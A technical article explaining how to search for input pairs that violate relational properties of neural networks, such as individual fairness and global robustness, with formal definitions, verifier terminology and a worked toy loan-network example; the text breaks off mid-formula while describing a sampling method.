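# Searching for input pairs that violate relational properties of neural networks

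## Properties that compare two runs of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose many internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on data. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application, and returns another list, often one score for each class it can choose. Its decision is the class with the highest score. Many requirements on a network concern a single input, such as the requirement that a photograph of a stop sign be classified as "stop sign". A relational property is a requirement that compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs, so no single run (one evaluation of the network on one input) can violate it. Verification tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs, while falsification only searches for inputs that violate it.

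Suppose a bank's network reads an applicant's age, sex, income, savings and requested amount, and answers "lend" or "refuse". A clerk enters one applicant twice, changing only the sex, and the network refuses the woman and lends to the man. Either decision might be sensible for someone with that income and those savings, and the bank has no list of correct answers to check them against. But comparing the two runs reveals a fault, because sex alone changed the decision.

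*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduces Themis, a software-testing tool built around this comparison. The paper's example is a loan program, tested by changing the applicant's race rather than sex. A tester usually needs an oracle, an independent way of knowing the right output. Here the tester only needs to check that the two outputs match, without deciding which is right. Comparing pairs also exposes discrimination that group averages hide. If the program favours men on some applications and women on an equal number of others, both sexes can receive loans at the same rate even though many applicants get a different answer because of their sex.

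### The general form

Write *f* for the network and *D* for its input domain, the set of inputs that the property covers. For two inputs, a relational property reads

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in D:\quad R(x,x') \;\Rightarrow\; S\big(x,\,x',\,f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

The condition *R* selects the pairs of inputs to compare, and *S* must hold for those pairs. A violating pair is two members of *D* that satisfy *R* but for which *S* fails. In the bank example, *R* is "same in everything except sex" and *S* is "same decision". Other names for a violating pair are witness, counterexample and discriminatory instance pair.

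The idea predates its use on neural networks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for requirements on the whole set of a system's runs. The motivation was computer security, where no single run can show whether secret inputs leak into public outputs. The paper also defined k-safety properties, the hyperproperties whose violations can always be demonstrated with *k* runs. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty but not a k-safety property, because enough fast runs could offset any *k* slow ones. Individual fairness, global robustness, monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds are all 2-safety properties when they compare inputs two at a time.

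An ordinary network's input determines everything that happens in a run, so a pair of inputs determines a pair of runs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore use self-composition, a standard technique. They treat two copies of the network as one larger function that maps (*x*, *x′*) to (*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)). A violating pair for the original network is then a single bad input for the larger function, so methods for one-run properties apply. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common language for writing queries to network verifiers, assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies by hand. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a version in which a query can declare a second copy of the same network, and they give monotonicity and global robustness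 as motivation.

### Four properties

Individual fairness is the bank's requirement. Split each input into its protected attributes *s* (features such as race, sex or age that should not affect the decision) and everything else, *x*. With *f* standing for the decision, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define the property as

$$\forall x\;\; \forall s_1, s_2:\quad f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2)$$

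The network must give an applicant the same answer whether the input lists the applicant as a woman or as a man. A pair of inputs that violates this requirement is a case of individual discrimination. Exact equality is too strict when the network returns a score, so *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

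This is a narrow notion of fairness. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call a closely related notion overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network. Galhotra and colleagues note that Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not consider race explicitly, but excluded minority neighbourhoods because it used features that correlate with race. A test that changes only race could not have revealed this problem, because race was not an input to the software.

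Global robustness requires nearby inputs to receive similar outputs, wherever in the domain they lie. In the version that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, adopt, it reads

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')| \le \delta$$

Here the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any one feature, and *f* with subscript ℓ is one chosen output. One example is adaptive cruise control, where two almost identical sets of sensor readings should not lead to drastically different control actions. For classifiers, a common variant requires the same class instead of a similar score, which causes problems for inputs near a decision boundary.

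Monotonicity says that raising a certain feature must never lower the output:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\quad x_i \le x'_i \;\text{ and }\; x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

A higher income, all else equal, must not reduce an applicant's credit score. The formula has to state that all other features are equal. Boetius and Leue's printed version, for an output that must not rise, constrains only feature *i*. Read literally, it also applies to two applicants with equal incomes and nothing else in common. Because it applies to them in both orders, their outputs must be equal, so the output can depend only on income. A search using that formula would report many irrelevant violating pairs.

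A Lipschitz bound limits how steep the network may be anywhere:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\quad \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

With *L* = 2, inputs that are 0.1 apart must have outputs at most 0.2 apart. For this property, *S* has to depend on the inputs as well as the outputs, because the permitted change in output grows with the distance between the inputs. If distances are measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, the property also implies global robustness whenever *L* is at most δ/ε, because inputs within ε of each other then have outputs within *L*ε ≤ δ. The converse fails because global robustness for one choice of ε and δ still allows the output to change by δ over a distance much smaller than ε.

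Some properties compare *k* inputs instead of two and require that no such group produce an unacceptable combination of outputs. For example, Akash and colleagues give the network the same person with every combination of protected attributes and count the clearly distinct outcomes. In one loan scenario, ten nearly identical applicants received widely differing approval probabilities.

### One free input or two

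Most research on robustness concerns an easier property than the global one. Local robustness starts from a given input *x*₀, say one photograph from a test set, and requires every input within ε of it to receive the same class:

$$\forall x' :\quad \|x' - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x')) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

In local robustness, *x*₀ is fixed and only *x′* varies. A search can run the network once on *x*₀, record the class, and then check each candidate *x′* with a single run, so local robustness is in effect a one-run property. In global robustness, both inputs vary, and Boetius and Leue write that they form a counterexample only as a pair. Varying both inputs also doubles the dimension of the search space. For an image of 784 pixels, a local search varies 784 numbers and a global search varies 1,568.

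Global properties take more effort to check than local ones, but they give a much wider guarantee. A network can be locally robust at every photograph in the test set and still behave erratically between them, where most of its future inputs will lie. Zhang and Sun make the same distinction for fairness. Checking fairness for one applicant means trying each value of the protected attributes on that person's file, which is often quick. Fairness over the whole domain covers everyone who might ever apply. A global property implies the local one at every point of the domain, but the local property can hold at some points without the global one holding.

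### Three possible results

An analysis of a relational property can find a violating pair, prove that none exists, or be inconclusive. The annual competition for network verifiers scores these answers as "violated", "holds" and "unknown" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), while Zhang and Sun write "falsified", "verified" and "undecided". Many tools instead print "sat" (satisfiable) when they find a violation and "unsat" when the property holds. Newcomers tend to reverse these two labels because they don't realize that the query describes the violation.

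Inconclusive results are common. In the competition, a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. For individual fairness, Zhang and Sun cite an earlier verification study of 25 classifiers that found violations in 19 and was inconclusive on the other 6.

A sound verifier reports "holds" only when no violating pair exists in the model and input domain it encodes. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether a violating pair exists. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they work with safe overestimates. Suppose the property allows two outputs to differ by at most 1, and the true maximum difference is 0.9. A verifier that calculates an upper bound of 0.95 has proved the property. One that calculates a looser bound of 1.4 cannot prove it, even though the property holds. An incomplete verifier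 may also return a spurious counterexample, which is a pair that appears to violate the property under the overestimate but does not violate it on the real network.

Definitions of completeness differ slightly between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds. If the verifier is also sound and always finishes, it decides every property correctly, since any result other than "true" means that a violation exists. They point out that, without soundness, a search that returns "true" whenever it finds no violation also counts as complete, because it never rejects a network that satisfies the property, even though its "true" doesn't prove that the property holds. Boetius and Leue use "completeness" to mean only that the verifier eventually stops.

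A proof covers only the model and input domain it encodes. A proof about applicants aged 18 to 80 does not cover one aged 81. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, a common number format, but 1 in double precision. They built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

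### Why a pair settles the matter and a failed search does not

A relational property is a claim about every admissible pair of inputs, so one counterexample refutes it. A counterexample is also easy to check. It is enough to run the deployed network on both inputs and confirm that the pair is admissible and that the outputs violate the requirement, regardless of how the pair was found. The competition relies on this when tools disagree. Ladner and colleagues require the tool that claims a violation to prove it, and they replay its inputs through a reference program rather than rely on the outputs it reported. This also filters out spurious counterexamples.

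A search that finds no violating pair does not prove that the property holds, because the search examines only some pairs and the property covers all of them. Akash and colleagues adapt Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software bugs to say that testing can show the presence of discrimination but never its absence. For image recognition, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial testing as giving an upper bound on robustness and formal verification as giving a lower bound. Suppose a search finds that a change of 0.03 flips the class, and a verifier proves that no change up to 0.01 does so. The safe distance is then at least 0.01 and below 0.03. More failed searches at 0.02 would not change either bound.

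### Gradients and projected gradient descent

Many searches steer by gradients. Pick a number that should grow as the pair gets closer to a violation, such as the difference between the network's two scores, and call it the loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each input feature: how fast the loss rises when that feature rises slightly. Computers obtain the whole list cheaply. A forward pass through the network computes the outputs, and one backward pass then computes all the slopes. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas a search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the inputs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) begins at a seed, the input or pair from which the search starts, takes a small step along the gradient, moves the result back into the allowed region, and repeats:

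$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha\,\nabla \ell(z_t)\big)$$

*z* is the pair written as one long list, α is the step size, ℓ is the loss and Π is the projection, which moves the point back into the region. When each feature simply has a lower and an upper limit, projection resets any feature that crossed a limit to that limit. Suppose two features must stay between 0 and 1, the current point is (0.95, 0.40), the gradient is (2, −0.5) and the step size is 0.1. The step leads to (1.15, 0.35), and projection brings it back to (1, 0.35). The method is called "descent" because it is usually used to minimise a loss, but a search that maximises the loss moves uphill.

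PGD is quick, but the gradient gives only the slope at the current point. A search can get stuck on a small local peak or start in a flat region where the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is to restart from many points. For one image benchmark in the 2026 competition, the proposers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to remove instances where it could find a counterexample. SoundnessBench instead deliberately includes counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, so it can be used to catch a verifier that wrongly reports "holds" when an ordinary search has found nothing.

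## Stating the violation as a search target

A search like PGD needs candidates to move through and a loss to climb. For a relational property each candidate is a pair of inputs, and the user has to decide how to build the pairs, what number to maximise, which violations to disregard as trivial, and which inputs to admit at all. A bad choice can waste the whole run, however good the search method. A very small loan network is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

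$$N(x,s) = x - 5.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 20s - 29)$$

Here *x* is a whole number from 0 to 10, such as a savings band, and *s* is a protected attribute equal to 0 or 1. ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The network approves the loan when *N* is above 0.

### Building pairs that satisfy the input relation

It is better to let the search vary a smaller set of numbers, chosen so that any values give a pair of inputs that satisfies the relation *R*. Two inputs drawn independently almost never satisfy it. If *R* requires two applications to agree on twelve unprotected fields, each with ten equally likely values, a random pair does so about once in a trillion draws. A penalty for disagreement helps, but the search can then accept a little disagreement to get a bigger violation, and return a pair that the property doesn't cover.

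For individual fairness, those numbers are the shared features plus two protected values. The search changes the shared features for both applicants at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe a tool called ADF that applies the same change to both inputs at every step. One of their datasets has 13 attributes, so with one protected, a pair takes 14 numbers to describe instead of 26. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, define a perturbation as a change to unprotected attributes only. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) presents the paired set-up as the usual one for automatic test generators.

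For global robustness, the two inputs must stay within ε of each other. Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, describe a pair by its centre *c* and a difference vector Δ:

$$x_1 = c + \Delta,\qquad x_2 = c - \Delta,\qquad |\Delta_i| \le \varepsilon/2$$

The centre can then go anywhere without breaking the relation. Their sampler sets every Δᵢ to plus or minus ε/2, so the two inputs in a pair are always as far apart as the relation permits. Near the edge of the domain, one of them can fall outside it. For example, a pixel with centre 0.99 and Δᵢ = 0.05 gives 1.04 and 0.94, but pixel values cannot exceed 1. Clipping fixes this and preserves the relation, because clipping two numbers to the same interval never moves them further apart. Boetius and Leue use a variant that starts from one input, adds an offset of bounded size and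 clips the result.

A search for monotonicity violations needs one input and a non-negative step in the chosen feature. *SMiLE* (2025), a method for making networks provably satisfy global relational properties, instead gives an optimiser lower and upper limits on each coordinate of the difference between two inputs. For monotonicity, both limits are zero for every feature except the chosen one, where only the lower limit is zero. For a Lipschitz bound, the two inputs can vary freely.

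### Turning two runs into one network

Most attack tools expect one network with one input. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, build such a network for PyFair, a tool that explores a network's paths with a constraint solver. Their dual network takes the list (*s*, *x*, *s′*), in which *x* stands for all the shared features. Suppose each layer of the original network multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*ᵏ, adds a vector *b*ᵏ and applies a function such as ReLU. Split the first matrix into the columns *W*ₛ, which multiply the protected attributes, and *W*ₓ, which multiply the rest. The first layer of the dual network is then

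$$\widetilde W^0=\begin{bmatrix} W_s & W_x & 0\\ 0 & W_x & W_s\end{bmatrix},\qquad \widetilde b^0=\begin{bmatrix} b^0\\ b^0\end{bmatrix}$$

In every later layer, the matrix has *W*ᵏ in its top-left and bottom-right blocks and zeros in the other two, and the added vector is *b*ᵏ written twice, one copy below the other. The zeros keep the two copies apart, and the repeated *W*ₓ feeds the same shared features to both. The loan network has two hidden units, ReLU(*x*), which equals *x* because *x* is never negative, and ReLU(2*x* + 20*s* − 29). For *x* = 5 with the protected values 0 and 1, its first dual layer computes

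$$\begin{bmatrix} 0&1&0\\20&2&0\\0&1&0\\0&2&20\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0\\5\\1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0\\-29\\0\\-29\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5\\-19\\5\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

ReLU turns the −19 into 0. Adding up each copy's two units and subtracting 5.5 gives scores of −0.5 and 0.5, so the network refuses the applicant with *s* = 0 and approves the otherwise identical one with *s* = 1.

PyFair's dual network ends in a comparison node that outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Huang and colleagues prove that the original network has a violating pair exactly when the dual network outputs 1 for some admissible triple with *s* ≠ *s′*. This works for a constraint solver, but it provides no useful gradient for a gradient search, because the output is constant except where it jumps.

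Boetius and Leue handle many properties with two auxiliary networks. The generator network turns a point in a box of permitted values into a pair or larger group of inputs. For fairness with *A* protected values, it copies one application *A* times and puts a different protected value in each copy. The satisfaction network takes the inputs and outputs and computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the property holds for that group. Boetius and Leue build both networks by hand from standard parts instead of training them, using identities such as max(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*. They express "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum. Chaining the generator, the copies of the original network and the satisfaction network gives one large network, and the relational property becomes "this network's output is never negative". They left experiments with the construction to future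 work.

Attack tools search a region of the input space for an input whose class changes. DNNF, the system Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer present in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, rewrites other properties into that form so that these tools can search for violations. It negates each property and splits the negation into alternatives, each a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. In one example, DroNet, a network that steers a drone, should keep its steering angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever it predicts a collision probability of 0.1 or less. The drone can violate this by turning too far left or too far right, so DNNF creates two search problems.

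For each problem, DNNF adds a layer in front of the network and two layers behind it. The front layer stretches the unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, onto the real input ranges. The layers behind receive a list *v* of the network's inputs and outputs. With the inequalities written as *Av* ≤ *b*, they compute

$$\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big((Av)_j - b_j\big)$$

Each term is the amount by which one inequality fails, so the sum is 0 exactly when the input violates the property. DNNF treats the sum as the score of a "no violation" class and gives the rival class a constant score of 0. If an ordinary attack lowers the first score to 0, the resulting input is a counterexample to the original property.

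Shriver and colleagues extend this to several networks by concatenating their inputs and outputs, which works equally well for two copies of the same network. Although their algorithm accepts more general input regions, their implementation handles only boxes, in which each variable has its own limits, or unions of boxes. It therefore helps to choose the parametrisation before applying the reduction. The condition that *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie within ε of each other describes a diagonal band, but becomes a box when written in terms of *c* and Δ, apart from clipping at the edges. A few extra layers can perform the clipping.

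The reduction works on joined networks. Shriver and colleagues wrote 291 properties requiring two image classifiers to agree, either everywhere or near a given image. None of the verifiers in the study could process the combined network, but several attacks found violations, and PGD found the most. These properties compare two networks on one input instead of one network on two inputs, but the combined network has nearly the same structure in both cases.

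### Choosing the number to maximise

The obvious objective for the loan network is the score gap, *N*(*x*, 1) − *N*(*x*, 0), since discrimination means that *s* affects the result. Versions of this objective are common. Zhang and colleagues pair each input with the protected variant whose output differs most from its own, then try to increase the difference. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a fairness-debugging tool for code editors, begins its search with gradient ascent on a discrimination score called QID.

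The loan network has only eleven possible values of *x*, so the gap is easy to compare with an alternative, min(*N*(*x*, 1), −*N*(*x*, 0)):

| *x* | *N*(*x*, 0) | *N*(*x*, 1) | Decisions for *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 | Score gap | min(*N*(*x*, 1), −*N*(*x*, 0)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5.5 | −5.5 | refuse, refuse | 0 | −5.5 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 | refuse, refuse | 0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −3.5 | refuse, refuse | 0 | −3.5 |
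| 3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | refuse, refuse | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | refuse, refuse | 0 | −1.5 |
| **5** | **−0.5** | **0.5** | **refuse, approve** | **1** | **0.5** |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | approve, approve | 3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 6.5 | approve, approve | 5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 9.5 | approve, approve | 7 | −2.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 12.5 | approve, approve | 9 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.5 | approve, approve | 11 | −4.5 |

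Only *x* = 5 is a violation. Up to *x* = 4, the gap is flat at zero, so a gradient search that starts there has no direction to move in. From 5 upwards, the gap grows by 2 per band, so the search moves up to *x* = 10, where the network comfortably approves both applicants. ADF checks the actual decisions at every iteration, so it would detect a violation it passed through, but a search that starts at 6 and climbs the gap never reaches 5.

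Measuring the gap in probabilities helps only partly. If the usual logistic function converts each score to a probability of approval, the gap no longer keeps growing with *x*, because probabilities level off near 1. But the gap is 0.24 at *x* = 5 and 0.35 at *x* = 6, so the maximum still falls on a pair that gets the same decision.

The alternative is to derive the target from the definition of a violation. The network must approve the applicant with *s* = 1 and refuse the one with *s* = 0, so *N*(*x*, 1) and −*N*(*x*, 0) must both be positive. The search maximises the smaller of these two numbers, which measures how far the pair is from a violation. At *x* = 2 the smaller number is *N*(*x*, 1), which grows with *x*, so the search increases *x*. At *x* = 8 it is −*N*(*x*, 0), and the search decreases *x*. The target is positive only at *x* = 5 and rises towards it from both sides. DNNF's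 sum of failed inequalities also guides the search to *x* = 5 here, with values of 1.5 at *x* = 4, 0 at *x* = 5 and 0.5 at *x* = 6.

The network refuses at *N* = 0, so a pair with scores 0 and 2 is a violation even though the target's value is only 0. It is safest to guide the search with the target but check whether a pair is a violation by comparing the network's decisions.

A weighted difference, *N*(*x*, 1) − λ*N*(*x*, 0), does not work as a search target in this example for any fixed λ, because its largest value always occurs at *x* = 0 or *x* = 10. Setting λ = 1 gives the score gap. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use a loss of this general type to find inputs that the network classifies confidently but a perturbation can still flip, but they adjust the weights during the search.

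The minimum target covers only one direction of discrimination. The opposite flip, where the network approves *s* = 0 and refuses *s* = 1, needs its own target, min(*N*(*x*, 0), −*N*(*x*, 1)). In the loan network this target never exceeds −0.5, because raising *s* can't lower the score, but in another network all the violations might go in this direction. A user can run two searches or maximise the larger of the two targets. A protected attribute with five values gives 20 ordered pairs, each with its own target. For networks with many classes, Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class *i*, looking for one input in class *i* and a partner outside it.

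The score gap is the right quantity for the version of global robustness in which two outputs may differ by at most δ. Fukuda and colleagues describe verifying that property as maximising the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network and comparing the maximum with δ. The gap fails on the loan network because the property there concerns decisions, and a large difference in scores need not change a decision.

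### Decision boundaries and trivial violations

If the property requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class, a search will find violations in practically any classifier, good or bad. On a straight line between two inputs from different classes, the class must change somewhere, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. For example, if *x* in the loan network could be any real number, the network would refuse *x* = 5.49 and approve *x* = 5.51 for *s* = 0, because its threshold lies between them.

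Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen conclude that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy this property under a non-trivial perturbation. Hu and colleagues still use the plain definition for classifiers. A pair that meets this definition proves little by itself. Hu and colleagues' loss is more informative because it measures how strongly the two outputs disagree.

One remedy is to protect only inputs that the network classifies with some confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the class confidence of input *x* in class *c* as the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class:

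$$\mathcal{C}(x,c) = D(x)_c - \max_{c' \ne c} D(x)_{c'}$$

*D*(*x*) is the network's list of scores. The confidence is positive when the network chooses *c*. For a class *c*, a confidence level δ above 0 and a given range of perturbations, the network is δ-globally robust if

$$\text{for all } x \text{ and every permitted perturbation } x' \text{ of } x:\quad \mathcal{C}(x,c) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

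The permitted perturbations can be small changes to every pixel, or changes in brightness, a shift of the image or a blacked-out patch. The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest δ for which the statement holds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes limits on this bound by turning the question round and looking for the most confident input that a perturbation can still flip:

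$$\max\; \mathcal{C}(x,c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{C}(x',c) \le 0$$

The two answers differ only by the smallest step the computer can represent. A falsifier can work on the same problem. If it finds an input with confidence 2 whose predicted class changes under a permitted perturbation, the minimal bound must be above 2.

Suppose that in the loan network *x* can be any real number, *s* is fixed at 1, *x* can change by up to 0.1, and refusal is a class with a constant score of 0. The approval threshold is then at about *x* = 4.83, where the score rises by 3 per unit of *x*. A change of 0.1 can lower a score of 0.3 to exactly 0, which means refusal, but it can't lower any higher score to 0. The minimal bound for approvals is therefore just above 0.3.

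Athavale and colleagues use a similar condition but measure confidence with softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Their property protects an input when its highest probability exceeds a threshold κ. With two classes, a κ of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 in the raw scores, and 0.999 to a lead of about 6.9. On a small network trained on German credit data, they found violations of global robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. When they tested fairness across ethnic groups on a network trained on COMPAS data on the risk of reoffending, they still found a violation at 0.99 and proved the property only at 0.999. That proof covers only pairs in which the network is almost certain about at least one person. I think the violation at 0.99 is the more important result.

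The other common remedy is an output tolerance, which compares scores and ignores classes. The applicants at 5.49 and 5.51 pass because their scores differ by only 0.02. But a tolerance can flag a large change in score that alters no decision and miss a small one that does. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to output tolerances for classifiers because a tolerance doesn't capture whether the class stays the same. Still, if no class score can move by more than *t*, the class confidence can move by at most 2*t*, so no input with a confidence above 2*t* can change class. A confidence threshold doesn't limit how far the scores can move while the class stays the same.

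A third option gives the classifier an extra class meaning "not robust here" and exempts any pair in which either input is assigned that class. Boetius and Leue note that this permits erratic behaviour on meaningless noise, which may be what the user wants. But the exemptions depend on the network's own output, so a network that put every input in the extra class would pass. Anyone using this definition should also check how often the network assigns that class.

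Individual fairness needs none of these exemptions if the two applicants match in everything except the protected attribute, because a network that ignores the attribute satisfies the property exactly, even at the decision boundary. A threshold can do harm here by excluding borderline applicants, whose outcomes a small bias can most easily change. The only violation in the loan network has scores of −0.5 and 0.5, a softmax confidence of about 0.62, so a search with κ = 0.75 would discard it. Athavale and colleagues' definition also lets the other features differ slightly, so the boundary problem returns and some threshold is necessary.

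### Encoding the admissible inputs

The search also needs a description of the inputs that can really occur. Huang and colleagues warn that a solver may otherwise return combinations of features from outside the intended domain. Ranges are the easiest part of this description to enforce. ADF applies a clip function after each step, which does the same job as the projection in PGD, but even clipping can change an input in unintended ways. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the attribute for native country has the value 100, a code for missing data, while the permitted values stop at 39. When the search lowers the attribute by 1, the clip function resets 99 to 39, which changes an unknown country to a specific one.

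Restricting savings to whole numbers can change whether a violation exists. If the 5.5 in the loan network is replaced by 4.9, both applicants get the same decision in all eleven savings bands. The network refuses both up to *x* = 4 and approves both from *x* = 5. A search over real numbers could still report a violation at *x* = 4.8, where the scores are −0.1 and 0.5. No applicant can have that value, and rounding it to 5 removes the violation. A gradient search can move through fractional values, but it has to round the pair before comparing the decisions.

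Categories such as occupation usually enter a network in one-hot form, with one input per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. The domain then needs an exactly-one constraint, which requires every entry to be 0 or 1 and the entries to add up to 1. Limiting each entry to the range from 0 to 1 is not enough, because it allows an input with 0.6 for teacher and 0.7 for plumber. Numbering the categories avoids this problem, but a step from category 7 to category 8 then has no natural meaning. For text, Zhang and colleagues restrict the search to replacing a word with one of its ten most similar words, for example "many" with "several".

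When there are several protected attributes, the property must specify how many of them have to differ between the two inputs. Huang and colleagues require at least one to differ. Athavale and colleagues' formula requires all of them to differ, so if sex and race are both protected, it excludes pairs of people of the same race and different sex. A single box can't express "at least one", which is an "or" condition, but a tool that accepts only boxes can search each pair of attribute combinations separately. With two sexes and five racial categories, there are ten combinations and 45 unordered pairs to search.

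Networks often receive normalised features, and the constraints must then be converted in the same way. Suppose a developer subtracts the mean from each feature and divides by its standard deviation, which is 12 years for age and 20,000 dollars for income. A tolerance of 0.05 then allows incomes to differ by 1,000 dollars but ages by only 0.6 years. Since the form records age in whole years, two "nearby" applicants must be exactly the same age, which whoever wrote the property may not have intended.

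Limiting the search to meaningful inputs is harder for images, because no known formula defines the set of meaningful images. The box of all possible pixel values contains mostly noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cover every input in the box, including the noise. Hu and colleagues added random noise images to the training data under an eleventh class, "meaningless", so that their networks could classify such inputs appropriately.

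## Gradient search for close inputs with different outputs

When neither input is fixed, a gradient search needs a rule for which of the two to move. Hu and colleagues proposed two methods in 2019. One moves the inputs in turn, and the other makes random jumps with both at once. Both methods look for a "global adversarial example pair", two inputs within ε of each other that the network puts in different classes. Neither input needs a correct label, so the search can test the network far from any labelled data.

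### Moving the inputs in turn

An ordinary attack on a classifier raises a loss computed from the input's known label, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives that label less probability. In the alternating method, the class that the network predicts for one input serves as the label for attacking the other. One round of global PGD goes like this:

1. Add random noise of up to ε per pixel to *x*₁, then clip the result to within ε of *x*₂.
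2. Take a series of small steps that raise the loss of *x*₁ against the predicted class of *x*₂, clipping after each step.
3. Hold the new *x*₁ still and treat *x*₂ the same way, with the predicted class of *x*₁ as its label.
4. Save the pair and start the next round from it.

Each small step changes every pixel by the same amount *a*, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

$$x_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_1 + a\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_1}\mathcal L(x_1,x_2))\big)$$

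In the loan network, if *s* = 1 for both applicants and *x* can be any real number, the score is *x* − 5.5 + ReLU(2*x* − 9) and approval begins at about *x* = 4.83. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the search starts with both inputs at 4.2, where the output is "refuse". The search first moves *x*₁ away from "refuse" to 4.3, as far as ε allows, and then moves *x*₂ away from "refuse" to 4.4. The inputs keep alternating through 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and in the fourth round *x*₁ reaches 4.9, where the output is "approve". The label for *x*₂ is now "approve", so the search would move *x*₂ down, but 4.8 is already the lowest value ε allows. The pair (4.9, 4.8) is a violation, and every later round returns it again.

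A search that maximised the difference between the two scores would get stuck near the start. The score has the same slope everywhere below 4.5, so once the inputs are 0.1 apart, moving either one alone can't widen the 0.1 gap between their scores. Above 4.5 the slope is 3, so two inputs 0.1 apart have scores 0.3 apart. If the property allowed a difference of at most 0.2, the search would miss this violation.

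### Jumping with both inputs

Alternating steps can also get stuck at a local maximum. The second method, GEVMCMC, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that proposes jumps and accepts only some of them. It starts with a few rounds of global PGD to collect pairs with large losses. Each later round draws 59 candidate pairs near the current one and keeps the candidate with the largest loss. With 59 independent draws, the chance that at least one is in the best 5% is just over 95%.

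The sampler draws each candidate's centre and difference vector Δ separately. The centre comes from a normal distribution around the current centre, with covariance

$$\Sigma = \lambda_0^2 I + (\lambda_m^2-\lambda_0^2)\,g g^{\mathsf T}$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the centre, scaled to length 1. The standard deviation is λₘ along the gradient and λ₀ in every direction at right angles to it. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hu and colleagues used 0.12 and 0.03. The bias towards the gradient is weaker than it looks. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the 783 other directions together contribute a typical movement of 0.84, so most of each jump is sideways. The distribution is also symmetric, with as many candidates downhill as uphill. Most of the climbing comes from keeping the best of the 59.

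The difference vector Δ uses the gradient more directly. On MNIST, each Δᵢ takes the sign of *gᵢ* with probability 0.95 and the opposite sign otherwise. On most pixels, the first input (the centre plus Δ) therefore shifts in the direction that raises the loss, and the second shifts the other way.

To decide whether to jump to the best candidate, the sampler uses a result from extreme value theory. If the largest of many independent draws settles into a distribution at all, that distribution belongs to a single family, the generalised extreme value distribution:

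$$F(l)=\exp\!\Big(-\big(1+\xi\,\tfrac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\big)^{-1/\xi}\Big)$$

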